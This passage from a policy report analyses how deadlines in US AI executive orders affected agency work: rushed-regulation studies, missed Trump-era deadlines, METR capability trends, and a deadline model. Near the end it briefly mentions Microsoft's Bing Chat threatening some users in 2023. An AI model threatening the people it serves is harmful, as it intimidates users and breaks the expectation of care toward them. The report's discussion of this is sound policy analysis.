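Rules issued at the end of a presidency offer another way to separate the effects of time pressure from those of politics. In 2008 the Bush White House told agencies to propose any remaining rules before 1 June. Agencies proposed 17 major rules after that date and finished eight of them between the election and the inauguration. In *Midnight Regulation*, Ellig (2012) found that these rushed rules scored 4.3 points lower on a 60-point scale than rules from other periods. Rules that agencies proposed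 before June but finished in the last weeks scored about the same as the rest of that year's rules. Both sets were last-minute priorities, so the difference suggests that lack of time lowered the scores.

Ellig offers two other explanations. The administration may have decided to issue the rushed rules whatever the analysis showed, or the surge of late rules may have overwhelmed OMB's reviewers. The effect is also small, and it was weaker in the study of 124 rules, where rushed end-of-term rules were not significantly worse on the analysis criteria alone.

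### More time and better analysis

Ellig and Fike measured time directly. They studied 71 proposed rules that OMB finished reviewing between 2008 and 2010 and found that a longer OMB review was associated with a better analysis. According to the Mercatus Center's summary, the benefit of each extra day shrank as the review went on, as Carpenter and Grimmer's model would predict. More time was still associated with higher quality for all but one rule in the sample.

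How agencies used the time also mattered. Analyses were more thorough when an agency had asked the public for information before proposing the rule, or had consulted state and local governments. The Energy Department, for example, published a preliminary analysis of efficiency standards for refrigerators, then collected more cost data and revised some of its estimates in response to comments. The link between expert advisory committees and the quality of analysis depended on the statistical method. Analysis was worse when agencies had held public meetings with interested parties. The researchers suggest that agencies may rely on what the parties have agreed, or may not write down what everyone at the meeting had already heard.

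Shapiro and Morrall similarly found in *Does Haste Make Waste?* that the longer an agency spent developing a rule, and the longer OMB spent reviewing it, the more information the analysis contained (summarized in Rutgers' *New Shapiro article in "Administration and Society"*, 2013). According to Porat, an earlier version of the study covered about a decade of analyses by the Environmental Protection Agency.

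Neither study can establish that more review time improved the analyses. Shapiro and Morrall acknowledged that OMB may need longer to read a detailed analysis, in which case quality would be causing the delay. Ellig and Fike also used case studies to support the idea that review improves the work. For instance, while OMB was reviewing the FDA's proposal for graphic warnings on cigarette packs, the FDA acknowledged in an added analysis that the benefits might be zero.

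The amount of information is also an imperfect measure of quality. Ellig and Fike point out that an agency can make an analysis longer and more complex while leaving out the important alternatives. Porat's comparison of rules under court and statutory deadlines has the same problem. He estimated thoroughness from the days of OMB review, the published rule's page count, and the days between proposal and final rule. A contested or badly drafted rule could score high on all three.

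Court deadlines also show that a deadline can seem to lower quality when the task was harder to begin with. Porat cites Art Fraas, a longtime OMB official, who recalled that rules with court deadlines tended to be more complicated. His staff could often check only the main issues before time ran out. Complicated rules are likely to contain more mistakes even without a deadline, so a simple comparison would wrongly attribute some of those mistakes to the deadline. In Ellig and Conover's regressions, which adjusted for some of these differences, court deadlines had no consistent effect, and in one of the five versions, rules with court deadlines scored significantly higher.

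### What applies to AI guidance

Rushed AI guidance should usually do less harm than a rushed drug approval, provided that someone later fixes the mistakes. Patients take a new drug soon after approval, and some may be harmed before anyone notices a pattern. A company can ignore a mistake in a NIST guide, and NIST can correct the text.

That condition is often not met, because agencies leave provisional documents unfinished, as they did with NIST's testing guidelines and most of the interim final rules that GAO examined. Errors in guidance are also easier to miss than errors in drug approvals. Doctors and patients report harm from drugs to the FDA, but nobody collects reports of companies that tested the wrong thing because a guide was unclear.

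The FDA evidence applies best to the last stage of the work. In drug reviews, the label seems to be the part that suffered. Staff finish this technical document near the deadline, ideally with outside advice. The misnamed set of test prompts in NIST's generative AI guide is the kind of error that similar time pressure would produce.

The December results suggest that having too much due at once is another risk. NIST released four documents and a software package on the same day in July 2024. Spreading the dates over two or three months would have had few drawbacks and might have left more time to check each document. Cohen and colleagues' idea of a second look after the rush would also have been useful.

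Agencies under the 2023 order faced smaller consequences for missing deadlines than the FDA did. In Carpenter and Grimmer's model, smaller consequences lead to fewer errors, so the FDA findings probably overstate the risk of errors in AI policy work. However, nobody has measured how much pressure the White House's fact sheets added.

The studies of regulations are closer in subject, but they measured completeness rather than harm. Still, they help identify which parts of an analysis writers drop when they are short of time. The health rules described benefits without putting a value on them, and nearly all the infrastructure risk assessments described threats without estimating their likelihood. The missing numbers usually take longer to work out than the descriptions, though a lack of data could also explain why they were left out.

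Ellig and Conover's main finding is a worrying fit for the 2023 order, which combined a presidential priority with short deadlines. But the order mostly left the conclusions open. For instance, the White House had not announced a preferred answer when NTIA studied open model weights. Analysts who expect their work to affect the decision have a reason to do it properly, even in a hurry.

Comparisons between tasks within the order are unreliable because the length of a deadline may have depended on the kind of work. The White House may have given the shortest deadlines to work that was nearly finished, which would make short deadlines look harmless. It may also have given them to the most urgent security questions, which are among the hardest, making short deadlines look worse than they are. Tasks without deadlines don't provide a fair comparison either, because many had no final product to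 judge.

Comparing the draft and final versions of NIST's generative AI guide avoids much of this problem, because the subject, the agency and the political sponsor stayed the same. The final version improved on the draft, which fits Ellig and Fike's finding that consultation is associated with better analysis. The guide's weakness in measuring risks fits Carpenter and Grimmer's formula, in which a few more months reduce uncertainty only slightly when the evidence is very noisy.

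## How have deadlines in later AI orders fared?

President Trump's AI orders have deadlines as short as those in the 2023 order, and agencies have missed more of them. Most delays under his orders of early and mid-2025 lasted days or weeks. His December 2025 order on state AI laws has a much worse record. Phillips Lytle's *Executive Order Issued to Restrict State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts it as the administration's seventh order on AI. Three of its main tasks were due on 11 March 2026, and almost nine months later agencies appear to have finished none of them.

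### The orders of January to July 2025

Trump signed a replacement for the 2023 order three days after revoking it. The replacement, the Trump administration's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave his advisers 180 days to "develop and submit" an action plan to him. It gave OMB 60 days to revise its two memorandums on how agencies use and buy AI. It also required the advisers to start reviewing work done under the 2023 order "immediately", but set no deadline for finishing the review.

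Later orders in May and July added more tasks. The May order, on the safety of biological research, covered the framework for screening purchases of synthetic DNA. In July, Trump signed three AI orders on one day, about exports, data center permits and what he called "woke AI".

| Order | Task | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OMB revises its memorandums on using and buying AI | 24 March 2025 | Two new memorandums dated 3 April, 10 days late |
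| January 2025 | White House advisers submit an action plan | 22 July 2025 | Published 23 July |
| May 2025 | The Office of Science and Technology Policy revises or replaces the DNA screening framework | 3 August 2025 | No new version by that date |
| July 2025 (exports) | Commerce sets up a program to promote exports of American AI | 21 October 2025 | Announced in late October, with a request for comments on how it should work |
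| July 2025 ("woke AI") | OMB tells agencies how to buy AI models that are free of ideological bias | 20 November 2025 | Memorandum dated 11 December, 21 days late |

The action plan was probably on time, because the order required the advisers to submit it to the president and did not mention publication. The plan is hard to check against the order in any other way, because the order asked only for a plan to achieve American "dominance" in AI and did not list what it should contain. The resulting plan recommends more than 90 actions. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology tracks them, but most have no due date, so agencies can't be judged late on those.

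The first delay is easy to excuse because OMB replaced both memorandums. The order told it to revise them only "as necessary", so it could have met the 60-day deadline by deleting a few passages. The second delay overlapped with a government shutdown that took up 43 of OMB's 120 days.

Biden and Trump each set a deadline for the DNA screening framework. Biden's 2023 order allowed 180 days to write it, and the White House released it effectively on time, on 29 April 2024. Trump's May 2025 order allowed 90 days to revise or replace it, and the White House missed that date. The second deadline was half as long and came while the same small office was also finishing the action plan, though revising a document should be easier than writing one.

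### The order on state AI laws

Trump wanted a single national standard for AI in place of 50 sets of state rules, but only Congress could enact one. In the meantime, he directed agencies to work against the state laws he considered excessive. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) mentions only one such law by name, a Colorado ban on "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unfair treatment of protected groups by automated systems.

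Agencies had some warning of the order on state laws. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025) reported on 25 November that the White House had paused the order, and LawAI, a legal research institute, found the final version extremely similar to a draft that had leaked that month. Anyone at Commerce or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) who read the draft had at least two weeks to prepare on top of the official 90 days.

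| Task | Time allowed | Due | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attorney general sets up a task force to challenge state AI laws | 30 days | 10 January 2026 | Set up 9 January |
| Commerce publishes an evaluation that identifies "onerous" state laws | 90 days | 11 March 2026 | Missed, with no sign of publication since |
| Commerce issues a notice making states with those laws ineligible for some broadband money | 90 days | 11 March 2026 | Postponed on 6 March, with no decision by 30 June |
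| The FTC issues a policy statement on state laws that require changes to AI models' "truthful outputs" | 90 days | 11 March 2026 | Proposed version issued 1 July, with no sign of a final one |
| The Federal Communications Commission considers a national reporting standard for AI models | 90 days after Commerce's evaluation | Not yet set | Waiting for the evaluation |
| White House advisers recommend legislation to Congress | None | None | Published 20 March |

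The Justice Department met its deadline, which only required it to create a task force. Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026) noted that the task force had not yet sued anyone, partly because Commerce was supposed to identify the state laws first. But the order let the task force challenge any state law it considered unlawful, whether or not Commerce had listed it.

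On 24 April, without waiting for the list, the Justice Department moved to join a lawsuit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had brought against the Colorado law. The department argued that the law violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences in how their products affect people of different races and sexes. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) pointed out that the department's press statement did not mention the task force, so the task force may or may not be behind the case. The law firm also found that Commerce still had not released its list.

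The legislative recommendation had no deadline, yet it came out 99 days after Trump signed the order, before any of the three tasks due on 11 March. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines*, published in April, described the four-page document as closer to a list of priorities than a concrete plan. The order had asked for a recommendation "establishing a uniform Federal policy framework", but the document left most of that work to Congress. In June, leading members of both parties harshly criticized a bipartisan House draft, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

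Of the agencies that missed a deadline, the FTC came closest to finishing its task. In April its spokesman told Axios that the policy statement would come out "very soon", and 68 days later the agency issued a proposal. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) dates the proposal to 1 July, 112 days after the deadline. The order had told the agency to "issue" a statement, so the proposal did not complete the task.

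The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) fills five pages of the Federal Register. It mainly argues that a company may be deceiving its customers if it distorts an AI system's answers for ideological reasons without telling them. The order also required the agency to explain when federal law overrides state laws that force such changes. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) gave Colorado's law as an example and described such a law as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

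The FTC proposed the statement before finalizing it, which gave the public a chance to object. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights group, asked the agency to withdraw the statement, arguing that it would violate the First Amendment by letting the FTC decide which AI outputs are accurate enough. EFF also argued that the agency has no power to override state laws that Congress has left in place. If the FTC had met the original deadline with a final statement, it would have heard these objections only afterwards, possibly in court.

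Two parts of the order have had little visible effect. The order directed agencies to consider attaching similar conditions to their other grants but set no deadline. The Associated Press reported in June that the White House had given no indication of withholding money or going to court against a state. The claim about going to court is hard to reconcile with the Colorado case, unless joining a company's lawsuit doesn't count. States did not seem discouraged, since legislators had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year, some sponsored by Republicans.

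### The broadband notice

The best-documented delay concerns money for internet access. In 2021 Congress created a $42 billion program to connect homes and businesses without adequate service. NTIA, the part of Commerce that had reported on open model weights, runs the program. About $21 billion remained after states planned their construction projects. The December order directed Commerce to explain how states could qualify for this money, and to deny non-deployment funds, the portion not meant for building networks, to states with "onerous" AI laws.

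Arielle Roth, who leads NTIA, announced on 6 March that the guidance would be late. She attributed the delay to the volume of public input and a meeting with state officials the following week, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). She did not mention the AI condition.

At a House hearing on 30 June, Roth promised guidance "this summer". Asked about state AI laws, she said there was "no final decision", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, objected that Congress had never made the money depend on whether a state regulates AI.

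On 3 September NTIA published a notice on a different use of the money. It lets states build connections to places that earlier rounds had missed, and leaves other uses to later guidance (Roll Call, *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*, 2026). A spokesperson then told Broadband Breakfast that this was the guidance Roth had promised for the summer. That seems to narrow the promise, because Roth had been answering a question about the non-deployment funds in June.

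The rest of the guidance may take much longer. NTIA intends to wait until it knows more about what the new connections will cost, according to Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026). The process allows up to 97 days to settle the list of places, 90 for bidding and 90 for NTIA's review. If NTIA waits for all three steps and each takes the full time allowed, the guidance would not come until June 2027, almost 15 months after the original deadline.

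The amount at stake also depends on those steps. Michael Santorelli of New York Law School estimated that the new connections could cost $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion. That would leave roughly $12 billion to $15 billion for other uses, so states with disfavored AI laws could still face a large penalty. *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026) reported that six senators from both parties wrote to Commerce at the end of September to ask for the missing guidance.

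### Government access to models, and the September accord

In June 2026 Trump signed an order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable AI models up to 30 days before their release. The Information, a technology news site, reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Without that information, outsiders cannot check what officials have delivered.

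The next deadlines apply to companies. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary accord with Trump on 29 September, agreeing to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Reuters reported the December deadline early that month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027.

The auditors are due before the standards they would presumably apply. The 2023 order had the same problem with its reporting rules for AI companies.

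### Why agencies met some deadlines and missed others

Legal risk best explains the pattern. The tasks that agencies finished on time or nearly so were creating a task force, sending a plan to the president and giving instructions to other agencies, and few people could have sued over them. The three tasks due on 11 March were all meant to pressure states without a new law from Congress. Axios called them "tough assignments on a tight timeline" because the policies were new and had to stand up in court. The order limited the broadband penalty to what federal law allows, which left Commerce to work out what that limit was.

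Carpenter and colleagues described an imbalance in which a missed deadline is obvious and a poor decision takes years to show. NTIA faced the reverse. If it had denied a state its money on weak legal grounds, the state could have sued within weeks, while missing the deadline brought a critical article and some awkward questions at a hearing.

Commerce's evaluation of state laws fits this explanation less well, since publishing a list doesn't itself bind anyone. But the list would determine which states lose broadband money and would start the Federal Communications Commission's 90 days, so Commerce had good reason to settle the legal questions first. The DNA screening framework is a clearer exception. It mainly sets conditions for federally funded research, and agencies set such conditions routinely, but the White House was still late with the revision.

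Novelty is hard to separate from legal risk, because the riskiest tasks were also the newest. OMB was rewriting its own memorandums. The FTC had experience with companies that exaggerate what their AI can do, but it had to develop an argument that a state law could force a company to deceive people. The DNA framework is again the exception, since the White House already had a text to work from.

There is little evidence about staffing, and no agency appears to have published how many people worked on these tasks. Until late August, NTIA was still approving states' construction plans, the program's main work, while also handling the disputed guidance. Its explanation in March was the volume of comments, which is partly a complaint about capacity.

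Agencies missed the deadlines for overriding state AI laws by months, even though Axios described that effort as one of the Trump administration's biggest AI priorities. Biden's staff had published a list of finished tasks at each milestone, whereas when Axios asked about the missing work, a Trump spokeswoman praised his policies in general terms and an official promised more progress in the coming months. The White House could also call state legislators directly about bills it disliked, and if that worked, Commerce's list mattered less.

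Outside scrutiny was weaker too. As of April 2026, Stanford HAI listed trackers for executive actions from 2019 to 2024 but none for later orders. Journalists and law firms filled some of the gap. Proskauer's *What President Trump's AI Executive Order 14365 Means for Employers* (2026), for example, warned employers that many agencies seemed to have missed their deadlines.

The strongest outside pressure came from members of Congress, who wanted the broadband money rather than the AI condition attached to it. Senator Deb Fischer, a Nebraska Republican, and two colleagues asked in March for another round of construction funding, and NTIA eventually provided one. Few members of Congress pushed for the part of the task that would have taken money away from states, and it is still missing.

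Some of the gap between the two orders' records also comes from how much each president asked for in 90 days. The 2023 order often required only a proposal, as with Commerce's rule on cloud customers. The December 2025 order told agencies to "publish" and "issue" results and specified what those had to contain, so the FTC's July 2026 proposal does not complete its task.

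## Does the pace of AI justify short deadlines?

An agency that spends two years on an AI guideline may finish with advice about systems nobody uses any more. Supporters of the 2023 order could therefore admit that haste reduces quality somewhat and still defend the deadlines. They also have a political argument that has little to do with AI, which is that the next president can revoke the order.

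### The case for hurrying

According to Fortune (2023), President Biden told his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, that the government could not move "at a normal government pace" on AI. He thought officials had acted too late on social media.

Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, was still making the argument after the order's last deadlines had passed. In CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), the transcript of an event at a Washington think tank, he said that the government had to match the technology's pace or "be left in the dust". He said the government starts from behind because private companies pay for the most advanced AI, and the government has little control over what they release. The Defense Department, by contrast, paid for much of the early work on nuclear technology, radar and the internet, so officials understood those technologies and could shape them.

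The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people depend on it that it is hard to change. Gary Marchant, an American law professor, called the legal side of this the "pacing problem". He argued that law falls behind because many laws are written as if technology stood still, and because legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to adjust.

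Collingridge's dilemma is a weaker argument for short deadlines than it first appears, because an agency that acts early, when a technology is easiest to control, also acts when it knows least about the technology's effects. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, which supports early guidance only if someone can and will correct it.

### How much AI changes before a deadline

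METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their progress with a "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons double about every 110 days.

If capability doubles every *d* days, it grows by a factor of 2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup> in the *t* days that an agency spends writing.

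| Doubling time | What it describes | Growth in 90 days | In 270 days | In 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 days | METR's November 2026 estimate | 1.8 times | 5.5 times | 10 times |
| 131 days | Models since 2023, revised tasks | 1.6 times | 4.2 times | 6.9 times |
| 165 days | Models since 2023, original tasks | 1.5 times | 3.1 times | 4.6 times |
| 196 days | Models from 2019 to 2025 | 1.4 times | 2.6 times | 3.6 times |

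The last three rates come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which replaced or added about a third of the test tasks. The change in tasks alone shortened the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Both estimates include models from 2025, when progress was faster. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024, when agencies did most of their work under the order. At that rate, capability grows by a factor of about 1.4 in 90 days and 2.75 in 270.

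The doubling time seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the estimates to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The time horizons of individual models moved a lot, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version. It may not stay constant, though. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed within about a year, but did not determine why (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026).

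It is less clear what the doubling means. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that tasks between about two and 30 minutes long are all of roughly similar difficulty for AI. A model can therefore go from three minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR estimates a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out a month after Trump revoked the order. Much of the growth while the order was in force was therefore in the easier range, so the multiples in the table overstate how much models improved. Models have since passed that range, so the technical case for hurrying is stronger now than when Biden made it.

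METR's tasks are also mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers, while most work is messier. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections from METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the projected task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR staff, who found none of them useful, though the newest models came closer.

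How long an agency should take to write a guideline depends on how fast the guideline will go out of date. Even a perfect measure of AI capability would not settle this, because a guideline does not become five times as wrong when models can finish tasks five times as long.

### When a short deadline is best

A small model with invented numbers makes the trade-off precise. Suppose a document gets better the longer its writers work, with diminishing returns, so that every *q* days they close half of the remaining gap to the best version they could write. Meanwhile its subject moves on, and its relevance halves every *r* days. After *t* days:

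quality = 1 − 2<sup>−*t*/*q*</sup>

relevance = 2<sup>−*t*/*r*</sup>

The value of the document is quality times relevance. It starts at zero, because nothing is written, rises as the writing improves, and eventually falls as the subject moves on. It is highest when

*t* = *q* × log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *r*/*q*)

This is the best deadline. It is short if the writers can do good work quickly or if the subject changes quickly.

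| Kind of document | *q*, in days | *r*, in days | Best deadline | Value at 90 days, as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of how a sector uses AI | 30 | 110 | 67 days | 96% |
| Advice about particular models | 90 | 110 | 104 days | 99% |
| General guide to managing AI risks | 90 | 365 | 210 days | 78% |
| New method for testing AI systems | 180 | 1,095 | 508 days | 44% |

The relevance of the first two documents halves each time AI capability doubles, and a 90-day deadline is close to ideal for them. For the new testing method, a 90-day deadline loses more than half of the attainable value. For the general guide, any deadline between 150 and 270 days gives at least 95 percent of the attainable value, so the choice between 180 and 270 days matters little.

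Even at its best deadline, day 104, the advice about particular models reaches only 55 percent of its potential quality and has lost nearly half of its relevance. Its value is then less than half that of the testing method delivered on time. An agency might do better to leave such advice to someone who can publish updates online every month.

The model is crude. It assumes that more time always improves the work, which was not true of the missing likelihood estimates in the infrastructure risk assessments. It also treats bad documents as worth little, when they may do harm.

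### How quickly guidance goes out of date

Advocates of urgency assume, in effect, that *r* is about as short as the doubling time. Some of the order's output became outdated that quickly. NIST revised its April 2024 claim about AI and biological attacks within three months. The order's provisional reporting threshold counted only the computing power used in training, and in September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first of a generation of models that also use a lot of computing power while answering.

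Other parts aged slowly. NIST's advice that a testing team should not include the people who built the model is as sound now as it was in 2024. GAO judged the infrastructure risk assessments partly by a NIST guide from 2012. METR's measurements also aged unevenly. The basic method dates from March 2025 and is still in use, but by May 2026 the tasks were too easy for the best models, and METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

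Most documents contain some material that goes out of date quickly and some that does so slowly, and a single deadline suits only one kind. An agency could put statements about what current models can do in an annex that it revises often, and take longer to develop the method. The AI Safety Institute did something like this when it added appendices to its testing guidelines.

### Why speed makes early work worse

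The pace of AI also limits what guideline writers can know. The newest models are the hardest to measure because testers run out of tasks difficult enough to tell them apart. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), a specialist, reports that she guessed in January that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By early March, a new model had already reached about 12 hours, and she called her forecast much too conservative. But the plausible range for that model was 5.3 to 66 hours, so a guideline written that spring would have had to rely on an estimate that could be about two times too high or five times too low.

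In the model, fast change shortens *r*, which makes the best deadline earlier. It also lengthens *q*, because writers need more time to reach the same quality when the evidence is poor and keeps changing, and a longer *q* makes the best deadline later. AI could therefore speed up without the best deadline moving much.

A hurried document can also set a lasting default. Commerce never finished a replacement for the order's provisional threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same number. The number may have been a reasonable guess. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) accepts that computing power is an imperfect sign of danger but argues that it may be the only workable one until governments can test models well themselves. Still, the order's revocation ended the process that was supposed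 to improve the threshold, while leaving lawmakers a number they could copy.

Advocates of urgency can reasonably reply to the point about poor evidence that waiting may not improve it. Casper and colleagues recall that after Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users in 2023, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Companies rarely have a reason to reveal such things, and researchers study what is easy to measure. If so, an agency that waits two years could still have incomplete evidence.

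### The argument over evidence-based policy

Researchers have argued over this. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 co-authors proposed in 2024 that policymakers should require strong evidence of the risks before committing heavily to a policy. In February 2025, a few weeks after Trump revoked the 2023 order, Casper and colleagues replied that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had used calls for more evidence to delay regulation for years. They also found the milestones in the 2024 proposal, such as a taxonomy of risks, too vague for anyone to tell when policymakers had reached them.

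Casper and colleagues base their main argument on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI systems, and process rules, which govern how they go about it, for instance by making them register large models, document risks or report accidents. Poor evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they argue that it is a reason not to postpone process rules, because these rules produce the missing evidence.

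Bommasani's group came some way toward this position in a July 2025 *Science* article by twenty scholars, with Bommasani as lead author. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), he said the article's central idea was to use policy to produce evidence faster, so that a shortage of evidence does not paralyze policymakers. He suggested that companies disclose more about how they reduce risks, let outsiders test models before release, and allow independent researchers to look for flaws without fear of legal trouble. He also acknowledged that people had used the demand for evidence to obstruct government action.

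The two sides still disagree about how much of this should be compulsory and how cautious to be about stronger rules. But their positions lead to nearly the same advice on deadlines, which is to set short ones for collecting information and longer ones for decisions that are hard to reverse.

By that advice, the 2023 order had its priorities mostly right. It allowed 90 days to start collecting reports from developers of the largest models, which is a process rule, and 270 days to study whether to restrict open model weights, which would be a bigger commitment.

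Casper and colleagues understate the drawbacks of process rules. They describe the main drawback of registration as extra paperwork for a few companies and call that risk practically negligible. But Commerce's reporting rule would have gathered data that the department considered extremely sensitive. A leak could have helped the people the rule was meant to guard against.

### Publishing early and revising on schedule

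One compromise is to publish a rough first version and set a fixed date for a better one. We can use the model to estimate the benefit by measuring value as the total use people get from the document over its life. For the general guide to managing AI risks, we assume a quality half-time of 90 days and relevance that halves in a year. A single version published on the best date, day 210, scores 0.54, where 1 is a perfect document available from the first day. Publishing a first version on day 90 and a revision on day 270 scores 0.65, about a fifth more.

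If the revision never appears, the early version scores only 0.42, so the compromise beats the single careful version only if the chance of a revision is above about 52 percent.

It is not clear that agencies reliably go back to finish or revise work they issue quickly. They later finalized only 45 percent of the interim final rules in GAO's study. Under the 2023 order, NIST revised its generative AI guide when a deadline required it, but the AI Safety Institute never finished its testing guidelines.

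METR's work shows that publishing early and revising later can work. METR published its time horizon estimates in March 2025, replaced some of the tasks behind them the following January, and lowered its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent. Anyone who had relied on the early figures could see what had changed. However, METR has an advantage over an agency because the time horizon is one of its main products and it has no presidential deadlines to meet.

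The people needed to revise a document are the same ones working on the next one. Buchanan told Axios (2024) in April that federal staff were doing the order's tasks on top of their existing jobs: "We didn't take things off their plate." When an order sets new deadlines every 90 days, agencies have little chance to revise what they produced for the previous ones. A deadline for the revision would help, since agencies did respond to deadlines. An expiry date on the first version would also help, as Marchant and others have recommended for laws on new technologies. Little is lost if a voluntary guide lapses because nobody had time to renew it, but letting OMB's rules on the government's own use of AI expire would be riskier.

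### The political case

None of this mattered for a task that the next president would cancel. A week before the 2024 election, Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation predicted in Roll Call's *Biden's AI national security memo calls for heavy lift* (2024) that a new Trump administration would "just pull the plug" on Biden's AI policy. Roll Call added that as many as 4,000 federal positions change hands with a new administration, so the officials who understood the unfinished work might leave too.

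Trump revoked the order on its 448th day. Gersen and O'Connell's average times for finishing rules with and without congressional deadlines give a rough idea of how far agencies would have gotten by then at a normal pace. At those averages, even an agency that published a proposed rule on the day Biden signed the order, which few were ready to do, would have finished 11 days before the revocation with a deadline and about a week after it without one.

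Binding rules faced an earlier limit because of the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets a new Congress cancel rules from roughly the last months of the previous one by simple majority. In 2025, that covered rules from about August 2024 onward. To be reasonably safe from cancellation, a rule on AI reporting had to be final by about the order's 270-day mark, but Commerce only proposed its rule six weeks after that.

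The political argument also affects deadlines for slow work. In the model, the best deadline for a new testing method is 508 days, which would have fallen two months after Trump revoked the order. Delivering the method on day 447 would have reduced its value by less than 1 percent, and a version due on day 508 might never have appeared. Even a patient president should therefore be reluctant to set dates beyond the end of a term. That reasoning supports a limit of about 14 months for the 2023 order, but it doesn't support a 90-day deadline for any task.

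Supporters of short deadlines rarely mention that a document written to beat an election looks partisan to the winner, who may throw it out for that reason. Buchanan thought this risk was small. At the December 2024 event, he said he expected "far more continuity" than change under Trump because, in his view, most of the order's ideas were not especially partisan.

### What survived the revocation

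By late 2026 he looked about half right. Revoking an executive order ends the tasks it assigned but does not cancel documents that agencies have already issued under their own powers. Trump's replacement order directed officials to suspend or change whatever conflicted with the new policy.

| Work under the 2023 order | Status on 20 January 2025 | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's guides to generative AI and secure development | Final | No sign that NIST has withdrawn them |
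| OMB's memorandums on using and buying AI | Final | Replaced in April 2025, with much of the structure kept |
| AI Safety Institute | Operating | Renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
| Screening framework for synthetic DNA | Final | Awaiting a revision that was due in August 2025 |
| Testing guidelines for powerful models | Second draft | No final version |
| Reporting rule for AI developers | Proposed | Never made final |
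| Rule on foreign cloud customers | Proposed | No final version on record |
| Annual infrastructure risk assessments | Second round due within days | Stopped |

Most finished work lasted in some form, but most drafts and recurring duties did not. OMB's 2024 memorandum is the best example of work that lasted. Its replacement kept the chief AI officers and a set of minimum practices, and merged the categories of AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety into one, "high-impact" AI. The incoming administration disliked the original order but still found it easier to edit a working set of rules than to start again.

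NIST's guides are less likely to survive unchanged. The Trump administration's action plan of July 2025 recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. The generative AI guide extends that framework and covers similar subjects.

The Department of Homeland Security published its final rule on H-1B work visas in December 2024, and the rule took effect three days before Trump's inauguration. Trump could not undo it by signing an order, because changing a final rule normally takes another round of proposal and comment.

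Finishing in time may not fully explain which items lasted. The items in the bottom half of the table also placed the heaviest demands on companies or needed continuing effort from agencies. The reporting rule had opponents in industry and Congress, and Trump's officials could have delayed or reversed a final version. NIST's guides survived partly because they are voluntary. A fair test would need both a binding AI rule that agencies finished early and a voluntary guide that they left in draft, but the order produced no such rule.

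The AI Safety Institute's survival was the least expected. In February 2025 Casper and colleagues thought the revocation might lead to its closure. They listed 15 measures that would help a government learn about AI risks and judged that the United States had only one fully in place, the institute. Two more, registration of large models and reporting of computing power, existed only as partial proposals that depended on Commerce's unfinished reporting rule.

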